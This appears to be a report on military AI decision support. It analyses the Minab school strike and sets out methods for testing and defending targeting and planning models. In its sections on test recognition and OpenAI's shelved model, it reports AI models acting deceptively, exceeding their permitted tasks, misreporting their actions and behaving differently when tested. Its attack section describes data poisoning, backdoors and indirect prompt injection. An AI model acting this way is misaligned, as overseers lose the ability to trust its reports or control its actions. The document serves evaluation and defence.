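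The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets, and points to outdated data instead. The two reports may not conflict, because "suggested" could mean anything from finding a site in raw imagery to relaying an existing record.

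No published account shows that any AI system decided to strike the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the strike, said that AI helped staff process information and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

The best-described effect of Maven is speed. In previous conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list, which included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes, Zee News reports. That assessment was unlikely to find the mistake, however quickly or well it was done, because a site labelled "Guard Corps facility" fits the objectives of a campaign against the Guard Corps. Staff would have found the school only by checking whether the label was correct.

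Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to do that check by flagging dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing has shown that its software was to blame. Both accounts can be true. If they are, nobody did the check, because the staff left it to the software and Palantir never considered it part of the software's function.

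Palantir has an obvious interest in its denial, but the denial is reasonable where the data are concerned. The company did not classify the site, write the 2019 note or store it in the wrong place. The denial is less convincing about the product as a whole, because software that ranks targets affects which ones busy people examine and what they think they still have to check. The published accounts don't establish whether the screen displayed the age of the classification. If it did, staff ignored a visible warning; otherwise, the design was poor even if the code worked as specified.

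Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for reasons to disqualify the target and for mistakes that human reviewers may have missed. Zee News cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the tools had already found some anomalies. This shows that such a check is possible now, but not that anyone asked Palantir for it before the war. "Some anomalies" also says very little about how well the tools work. A user would need to know how many out-of-date records they miss. Staff who once assumed without good reason that Maven checked for such records now have a better reason to assume it, and may look even less carefully themselves.

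### Many reviewers with one assumption

People reviewed the target repeatedly, in a process that involved intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), legal advisers and commanders. Confidence in its classification as a military target reportedly stayed high throughout.

Five reviews give more protection than one only if more than one reviewer checks the classification independently. If each reviewer independently misses a wrong classification one time in five, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if four of them accept the classification they receive and only one looks at the place afresh, the error gets through one time in five, even though the five signatures give the impression that many people have checked.

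This seems to be roughly what happened at Minab. The lawyer could correctly conclude that a Guard Corps facility was a lawful target, and the targeteer could correctly choose a weapon for a building of that size, while the school stayed on the list. The published accounts do not explain why the imagery specialists, who were best placed to see a playground, did not stop the process. They may have looked at old pictures, let an old label influence how they interpreted recent ones, or spent only seconds on the site.

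A civilian-harm team maps where civilians live and work, assesses whether any are likely to be present, and suggests ways to strike with less risk to them. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one as part of wider Pentagon cuts, and no team member reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to The New Indian Express.

The full team of ten might have found the school, but only if they had started at once and done nothing else. If a proper review of one site takes half an hour, a list of 1,000 sites needs 500 hours of work. That is about six weeks of 12-hour days for one person, who could not have covered the list in time, or just over four such days for each of ten people. The team would have needed a rule for choosing which sites to review first, and the age of each site's record would have been a good one.

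The attack came as school staff, who had just learned that the war had begun, were sending pupils home. According to Airwars, many parents said they had half an hour or less between hearing that the school was closing and the strike. A Human Rights Watch researcher said investigators should ask whether those responsible ought to have known that the building would be full before midday. A night strike would have killed far fewer people even with the site mislabeled, but planners who are confident that a site is military have no reason to think about school hours.

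### The UN finding and the US response

On 17 September 2026 the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same finding about a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The finding isn't binding, but Hindustan Times notes that it could eventually support cases in international courts.

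Anzalone's article describes the mission as concluding that the US intentionally targeted the school building. That is not a finding that US forces knew it was a school. The published finding is that the attack was indiscriminate, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) summarises the mission as saying that US forces acted recklessly before the strikes. Together, these suggest that US forces meant to hit the building but did too little to establish what it was. On that view, a wrong database entry is a weak excuse, because the attacker had a duty to check it.

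The White House attacked the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, but did not address the evidence. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, a newsletter article by Shalev (2026), reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The military may have known the basic facts long before any of this. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

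The US response creates a practical problem as well as a moral one. Other commands and NATO also use Maven, and until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, their officers have to learn from leaks which of their own databases might have the same fault.

### Hazards, signs, safeguards and owners

The table sets out the trace in order. The hazards and most of the signs come from the press accounts. The safeguards and owners are proposals, since nobody has published a list of who was responsible for what.

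| Link | Hazard | Sign at the time | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classification | A true record goes out of date | Walls, separate entrances and a playground in satellite images | An expiry date, and a fresh look before the site can go on a strike list | The agency that keeps the target database |
| 2019 observation | A correction sits where targeting staff can't see it | Two systems describe the same place differently | A "disputed" mark on the target record until an analyst settles the question | The managers of both databases |
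| Compressed timetable | Targets outnumber the hours available for checking | A simple count of targets against staff hours | Strike recently checked sites first and hold the rest | The commander who sets the pace |
| Maven's list | An old label looks like current knowledge | No date beside the label, or an old one | Display the date and source of every classification | The Maven programme office and Palantir |
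| Reliance on Maven | Everyone thinks someone else is checking | Staff and supplier disagree about what the software checks | A signed statement of what it does not check, and drills with records known to be out of date | The headquarters that uses it |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody has the job of looking for civilians | A target file without a civilian-harm reviewer's name | No name, no strike | The CENTCOM commander, and the officials who fund the team |
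| Human approval | Reviewers repeat one assumption | Every review cites the same record | One reviewer works from recent images without seeing the label | The officer who approves the strike |

None of these safeguards needs AI. The expiry date needs a calendar, the "disputed" mark needs an ordinary link between two databases, and the rest need people with enough time and the authority to say no. It is therefore hard to argue that only better AI could have prevented the Minab strike.

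AI could still reduce the work that some of the safeguards require. Software that compares old and new satellite images could search thousands of sites for new walls or sports pitches and send the most changed ones to an analyst. That would be a good use of AI by the standards for assigning roles, provided that nobody treated unflagged sites as confirmed military targets.

### The people who connect the parts

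Researchers who study military AI call the people who link a system's developers with its users "integrators". They can include programme managers, data engineers, contractors who set up the data feeds and officers who write the local procedures. Integrators decide which databases feed the software, what the screen displays and who sees the output next. The press accounts of the Minab strike do not mention integrators, and their part in it is unknown.

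Yet several of the failures were in the connections between parts, which are what integrators work on. The notes system had no link to the targeting database. CENTCOM staff and Palantir had different ideas of what Maven did. The approval process did not require the civilian-harm team's involvement. A developer who checked only the software, or an officer who checked only whether people had followed the approval procedure, might find nothing wrong.

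An integrator could have found the broken link by entering an invented site in the targeting database as a barracks, recording in the notes system that it had become a clinic, and checking the planner's screen a week later. If the screen still showed a barracks, corrections weren't getting through. This test requires no knowledge of how the AI works, and integrators should repeat it whenever someone adds a data source or replaces a model.

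Intelligence agencies keep some databases separate for security, and an analyst with 1,000 targets to review can't read every comment ever made about each one, so connecting every database isn't the solution. A "disputed" mark would avoid most of these problems. With it, a planner could see that someone with access to other information disagrees with a target's label, but not who or why, and a person with the right clearance could then investigate. The mark would lose its value if analysts used it too freely, so someone would have to track how many disputes turned out to be justified.

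Integrators also influence how a ranked list narrows the choices. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the list hides the sites it leaves out, but it can also change how people look at the sites on it. A reviewer who opens a file headed "target 412, Guard Corps facility" is likely to ask whether, how and when to strike it, rather than what the place is, because the software or the database has already labeled it.

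It would be better to give some imagery analysts only the coordinates and a recent picture, with no label, rank or confidence score, and ask them what they see. If one of them describes a playground and sports markings at a supposed military facility, that is a reason to stop. At ten minutes a site, twenty analysts could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours each. Making the reviewers more senior would not fix the problem, since they would still read the same heading.

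## Testing the model's accuracy, consistency and judgement

The record behind the Minab strike was wrong before any software read it, but a model can also make mistakes when its data are correct. Testers can catch many of those mistakes by running the model alone on cases with known answers. They need separate trials to test how officers respond to its output.

### Building a test set from the role

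Testers can work out most of what they need to collect from a good role statement. If the role is to rank vehicles in drone video, they need video shot from the heights and angles at which the unit flies, and a record of what each vehicle really was. That record must come from a more reliable source than the video, such as a ground report. Otherwise the test only measures whether the model's answers match those of whoever labelled the video.

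A planning problem can have many good answers, so testers need a scoring guide that allows for them. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides one for mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. Each of its ten fictional crises is a packet of ten to twelve documents, including some unconfirmed reports and figures that don't agree. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. In one scenario, US forces must protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare for a regime change that nobody has approved, and a brief passes one item only if it points out the tension between these two tasks. A brief can lose points on other items, for example by presenting a moderately confident judgement as a confirmed fact.

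Test cases should also be new to the model, because a model that trained on the answers can score well without being good at the task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept their packets off the internet until they had tested the models, then published everything, so later models may have trained on it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, held back their full question set for this reason. A headquarters can use a public benchmark to shortlist models, but it needs to test a model on its own private cases before relying on it.

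### Accuracy by type of case

A single accuracy figure depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a vehicle detector correctly identifies 98 per cent of 900 vehicles in the open and 60 per cent of 100 vehicles under netting. Its overall accuracy is about 94 per cent. If the enemy then puts netting over all its vehicles, accuracy in the field falls to 60 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

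The October 2026 results from *MA-Bench* show a similar spread in planning. The best of the twenty models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when the answer was in a single document, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer something that wasn't in any document. The models scored 72 per cent on listing the limits on an operation, but only 31 per cent on working out what the commander would still need to know before deciding.

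About six in ten of the missed requirements were plain omissions, which an officer reading the brief is unlikely to notice. The 3,000-word limit on each brief caused some of these omissions. When the researchers removed it, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score rose by 0.078 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs written by human staffs for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 62 per cent is worse than tired headquarters staff would manage. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, though the low scores are unlikely to help it sell the technology.

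Terrain and type of war also affect how well models perform, according to *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a March preprint that uses 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. On a 0-to-1 scale for the quality of tactical decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. These scores call for some caution because three of the nine models also served as judges, and because the preprint dates all its tests to January and February 2026, although one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, was not released until March.

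### Does stated confidence match results?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a standard way to check this:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a model that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose three models assess the same ten sites, six of which are military.

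| Model | Stated confidence that a site is military | How many were military | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| C | 80% for five, 40% for the other five | 4 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.20 |

Model A's score is the average of the squares of its errors, six of 0.1 and four of 0.9. It is overconfident and scores worse than a model that gives every site a 50 per cent chance. Model B is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between sites, because it gives them all the same probability. Model C is both calibrated and useful. Testers should therefore report the Brier score together with a table comparing confidence with results. Ten sites are far too few for a real test, which needs hundreds in each band of confidence.

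Language models often express confidence in words, and those words can fail to match the evidence. In the section of the *MA-Bench* briefs that lists known facts, models made the mistake that experts were looking for in 44 per cent of the cases where they could have made it. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

A model's expressions of doubt don't show that it is well calibrated either. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and explain their reasoning on every turn. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

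### Repeating and rewording the question

Two officers may ask the same model the same question and get different advice. Testers can measure this by asking each question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with Scale AI to test how consistently models answer. They posed 9,514 nuclear-policy prompts to eight models, five times each, with the options in random order. The results, published in August 2026, show that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. The figure was 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 per cent of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike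 in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

Requiring five matching answers is a demanding standard, because a model that picks one of two options 84 per cent of the time will give five identical answers only about 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also used a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. An operator could lower it to get steadier answers, but this would mostly hide how close the model was to choosing something else. It would be better to show the officer the split, for example that the model recommended waiting in three runs out of five.

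A model can give consistently bad answers. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

Rewording a prompt tests a different kind of consistency. A 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed models' decisions. Testers have to decide beforehand which changes to a prompt should matter. For example, reordering the intelligence reports shouldn't change the recommendation, but adding a hospital beside the target should.

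Some changes are hard to classify. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap could be prejudice, but it could also reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers avoid calling it bias.

### Testing unfamiliar conditions

Developers often divide one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then show the same villages and weather and come from the same cameras, so the test is too easy. For a harder test, developers can keep all images from a region, season or sensor that the unit might encounter out of the training data, and test the model only on those images.

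Testers can deliberately degrade the information they give a language model. Li and colleagues removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, and in separate runs replaced similar shares of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They report that performance fell severely as information was removed. A headquarters could use the same method to find when its own model should stop making recommendations and request more reports.

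Testers should also use the same copy of the model that troops will use. Engineers often compress a model so that it fits on a small computer at the front, by storing its parameters less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per parameter to 4, it stayed within the law in only 7.5 per cent of legally constrained decisions, down from 31 per cent. The original was already unfit for the job, but testing it would not have shown how much worse the compressed copy was.

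### How many trials are enough?

A model that passes every test may still fail in use, because the test may have been too short to include a failure. If a model fails on a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a model failing at that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run:

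(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers need 299 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. If one trial fails, they need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim about 1 per cent. They need the full number of trials for each type of case the claim covers, so four kinds of terrain in two seasons would take 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials, all without a failure.

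The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, but in military testing they often aren't. Three hundred images from the same drone flight are closer to one trial than to 300, because if the light causes an error in one picture, it will probably cause one in the next. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per flight and r is how strongly results within a flight are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 flights of ten images each and r = 0.5, the 300 images count as only about 55 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

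Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues faced this problem with their planning briefs. They graded 1,020 briefs from only ten scenarios, so they calculated their margins of error from the number of scenarios. The margins are about ±0.08, too wide to separate models ranked next to each other.

Failures in war can also cluster. If the model misidentifies a new kind of decoy, ten mistakes among 1,000 targets could all happen on the same morning in front of the same brigade.

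The other assumption is that the test cases resemble those the model will face later. In war the enemy can influence those cases. An enemy who learns that the model misses vehicles under farm netting, for example, can use it more. More trials of the same kind won't address this, so deliberate attacks need separate testing. The minimum of 299 trials therefore supports a claim only about specified conditions, and the claim no longer holds if those conditions change.

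### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the published evidence on language models' judgement comes from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented countries. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and apart from GPT-4 they did little to de-escalate, even in neutral scenarios. The researchers suggested that the models escalated because they had learned from academic writing that is mostly about how countries escalate, but did not test this.

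The March 2025 CSIS foreign-policy benchmark used single questions instead of a running game. Jensen and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios and swapped different countries into them, which gave 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, which used newer models and different questions, the models gave the United States the least escalatory advice. A bias measured on one set of models and questions therefore doesn't reliably predict the bias in another.

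*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined targeting in 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one of these in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth.

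Each simulation involved up to 252 choices, so even Llama, which averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, chose one less than 2 per cent of the time. That is still a large number of strikes on places such as hospitals and refugee camps. The strikes also became more harmful, with estimated civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rising from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The estimates come from a few historical attacks, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting casualties.

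Knowing the law doesn't seem to prevent the behaviour seen in Drinkall's simulations. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of 519 questions on the law of war and rules of engagement, GPT-4o averaged 95.4 per cent accuracy, the joint highest of the twenty models in the results. An armed force that tested GPT-4o only on legal questions would have missed what it did in the simulations.

Payne ran 21 games in February 2026 between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced what it would do before secretly choosing an action, so it could bluff. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a higher figure from the same paper, 95 per cent, which counts every game in which at least one side used them. No model made a concession in any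 game, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A commander with an hour to decide would want to know this. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two of its games (14 per cent), but in both it had chosen something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents raised its choice to the maximum. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so once.

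### Would a model advise a real commander this way?

These results may not predict the advice a model would give in a real headquarters. The models played heads of state, whereas a decision-support system advises a staff officer. They often had to choose from a fixed list of options, which sometimes included a refugee camp. Jensen and colleagues concede that their multiple-choice format doesn't approximate real use, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain model they tested.

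The studies give the objection some support. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of its games against other models, but every model in the CSIS nuclear benchmark, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation responses. The gap is partly because the first figure counts whole games, which last about 16 turns on average, and one nuclear strike in any turn is enough for a game to count. The test format probably explains much of the rest. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the chance that a model will recommend a nuclear strike to a general.

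Simulations are still worth running, because nobody can test a model's advice in a real nuclear crisis. They can reveal a weakness nobody had thought to look for, such as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, and testers can then check for it in the system a headquarters plans to use. A bad result is a reason to investigate or choose another model, but a good result is much weaker evidence because the next scenario may expose a different weakness.

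A more realistic test is to let the system process real reports during an exercise or operation without showing anyone its output. Testers can later compare its recommendations with what the staff decided and what happened. This takes longer and costs more than a benchmark, and it can't test plans that nobody carried out.

Even experts find the answers hard to judge. When four trained planners graded the same 190 items from *MA-Bench*, they split two against two on 26 of them. Testers should have several officers grade any test of judgement and report how often the officers disagreed.

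### Invented facts, agreement and refusal

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. A simple test is to ask the model for something that isn't in the documents it was given, such as the strength of a battalion that appears in none of them. The model should answer that the documents don't contain this information. Testers should also trace every claim in a sample of ordinary summaries to its source.

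*MA-Bench* found that only 1.6 per cent of the missed requirements involved incorrect or unsupported content, but this figure is weak evidence of how often models invent facts. The AI judge that graded the briefs never saw the source documents, so it could detect an invented fact only if that fact conflicted with one of the experts' items.

Models may also be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. Testers can check for this by giving a model the same packet three times, with a covering note that says the commander prefers the northern bridge, prefers the southern crossing, or has no preference. The model fails if its recommendation changes to match the note, because the facts in the packet are the same. In a rough parallel from the CSIS nuclear benchmark, adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased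 DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points. The same sentences increased the rate for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 by about 4 points each and had no significant effect on the other five models.

Models can also refuse lawful requests. Commercial developers train them to avoid helping with violence, but a military lawyer may need to ask about the effects of a bomb in order to protect civilians. Estimates of how often models refuse vary widely. *ARMOR 2025* reports rates of 1.7 per cent or less, with refusals concentrated in serious matters such as the treatment of detainees. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent of scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4 per cent. All three refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which Li and colleagues say were just as violent.

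The choice of questions explains some of these differences. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes test questions that its researchers chose partly because current models were likely to refuse them. This is a good way to find refusals, but the resulting rate will be higher than soldiers see in daily use. The paper also separates outright refusals from vague deflections and from cases where the model declines for lack of information. This last group should be counted separately because a model should decline when it doesn't have the facts.

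Some refusals are hard to notice. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's planning briefs mid-sentence, with no explanation. The filter cut off every brief in one crisis and four of five in another. A hurried reader could mistake a truncated brief for a complete one, so the software around the model should detect the cut-off and warn the user.

The test set should also include unlawful requests. A developer can reduce the refusal rate to zero by training a model to help with anything, and that model would get a perfect score on a test of only lawful requests.

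### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect signs that it is in a test, such as countries called "Actor A" or an unusually neat list of options, and behave differently. If it is more careful in tests than in use, its scores will overstate how careful it is in use. It may also be less careful in tests, if it treats a crisis as a game and takes risks that it wouldn't recommend to a real staff.

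Testers can check whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by writing two versions of each case, one in the usual test format and one that looks like the unit's real message traffic, with its abbreviations, misspellings and irrelevant reports. If the model does clearly better on the version in the test format, the testers should distrust its other scores. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Running the system silently on real reports avoids much of the problem.

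### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that, after internal tests, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

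Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The press accounts don't include the scores or the passing standard, so outsiders can't judge how badly it failed. OpenAI designed, ran and graded the test itself, but it had a commercial reason to release the model and didn't, which makes the result easier to believe than a pass would have been.

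A headquarters needs the same kind of test for any system that can use tools. Suppose a planner asks for two supply routes and the system can also send messages to units. Testers could design the task so that contacting a unit without permission makes it easier to finish, then see whether the system does so. They should check the computer's logs, because GPT-6.1 Astra's failures included misreporting what it had done.

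### Why every update needs retesting

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two may be connected, since a model that keeps trying for longer may also be less likely to stop at a limit. Buyers therefore can't count on a newer version being better at everything.

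An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce serious new mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 930. The new model may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are missed clinics that the old model recognised, the unit shouldn't accept the update. Testers can find these mistakes only by running both versions on the same cases and reading the ones where the new model does worse.

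Jensen and colleagues say their findings hold only for the versions they tested. The same limit applies when someone changes the instructions, data sources or amount of compression of a model a unit already uses. When the Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven, test results for Claude stopped being evidence about the system. If an AI judge grades the tests, replacing it also means checking the new judge's grades against those of human experts.

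CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends running tests and audits like these routinely. Computers can repeat most of them in a few days, which is fast enough even for the Pentagon's target of adopting new models within 30 days. Tests that depend on people take longer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write a single brief for comparison. The unit should keep using the old model until those tests are finished, so its contract should require the supplier to keep that version available.

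## Testing the system against deliberate attack

Accuracy tests treat a model's mistakes as chance events. An enemy can cause mistakes on purpose, and will choose the ones that help most.

Suppose an army has 1,000 vehicles and five kinds of disguise. Each disguise hides 40 of the vehicles from a detector, and no vehicle has more than one disguise that works. If crews pick disguises at random, the detector misses about 4 per cent of the vehicles. If they learn which disguise works on which vehicle, it misses 200 vehicles, or 20 per cent. If the army then sends only those 200 forward, the detector misses all of them.

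Testers can write the difference like this, where x is a case and d is any change the enemy is able to make to it:

Ordinary error = average over x of [1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

Worst-case error = average over x of the maximum over d of [1 if the model is wrong on x after change d, otherwise 0]

Nobody can try every d, so a test under attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Even a good estimate of that error may be the wrong measure of risk. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper from a US defence and intelligence working group, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) ask when a percentage is the best way to judge the risk of attack and when a single catastrophic event matters more.

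### Where attacks enter

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by stage, by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls and knows. The risk annex in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (TAID Working Group, 2025) uses a shorter list of evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks.

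The most useful question for a headquarters is where an attack enters, because that determines who can stop it. It can enter through the training data, the live images and text, the suppliers, or the software around the model. Accidental errors like the Minab record can do the same damage, but an attacker can adapt when someone adds a check.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something false. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal widespread damage, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, or hidden trigger, which leaves the model working normally until a particular pattern appears in the input. A detector with a backdoor could pass every test in peacetime and then label any launcher with a certain marking as a civilian truck.

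Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that about the same small number of poisoned documents could affect language models of very different sizes, so a larger training set doesn't necessarily weaken the attack.

The main safeguard is a provenance record, which shows where each example came from, who labelled it and who has handled it since. Shipp and colleagues want this chain of custody to cover the labels as well as the data. Keeping these records takes work, and a strict rule requiring them would exclude much of the material on the internet. Developers can also compare a file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one its publisher released. This check matters because a large public dataset is often a list of links to pages that other people control and can change. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the same as the one the publisher fingerprinted,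 but that file could already have contained malicious data.

Developers can also remove training examples that look unusual. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy poisoning. Filtering this way could also remove genuine pictures of rare vehicles, which a military detector particularly needs.

Retraining on clean data can repair a poisoned model if someone has kept some. But routine retraining on new data gives the enemy another chance to interfere. Shipp and colleagues describe "boiling frog" attacks, in which the data shift so gradually that software for spotting unusual activity comes to treat hostile activity as normal. Testers should compare each new version with one from a year ago as well as with last month's, because each monthly change may look harmless.

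### Deceptive images and text

An evasion attack alters the input to a working model so that it gives a wrong answer. Researchers have done this to systems that read road signs and recognise faces. A person may see nothing odd in the altered image, and the TAID Working Group points out that this makes the mistake hard to understand. An attack could make a military detector miss a launcher or mistake a bus for one. An enemy might want the second error so that the other side is seen killing civilians.

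Attackers often don't need advanced mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool it, made with fairly simple image edits. A military red team should therefore include people who know camouflage and decoys, as well as computer scientists.

Language models have a different weakness, which is that they receive their instructions and the documents they read in the same stream of text. Someone who controls a document may therefore be able to give the model instructions, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. This can make a model summarise a source falsely, hide a source or leak private information. Most businesses can at least try to keep hostile text away from their models, but an intelligence staff has to collect enemy text as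 part of its job.

One defence is to retrain the model on hostile examples with the right labels. This is among the few methods against evasion that have held up fairly well, but it takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Two other methods offer mathematical guarantees, but one covers only limited changes to some of the inputs, and the other needs too much computing for most large models.

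Input checks are meant to block suspicious material before the model uses it. They cause delays and false alarms, and they are weaker than they seem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as building a model that such inputs can't fool. Other researchers defeated ten published detection methods.

A second sensor, as in the farmland rule, helps if it is independent of the first, but it takes extra flying time and the enemy may prepare for both. Feeding data from both sensors into one model isn't enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining types of data doesn't by itself make a model robust, and that researchers have attacked several types at once. It would be better for the second sensor to record something different, such as heat, and for a separate system or person to interpret its data.

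For text, the most dependable safeguard is to restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. A model that reads intercepted messages shouldn't be able to send messages or open unrelated files. Staff will find this inconvenient because they have to move results between systems themselves. These restrictions also don't prevent a false summary, so analysts still need to read some of the original messages.

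### Compromised suppliers

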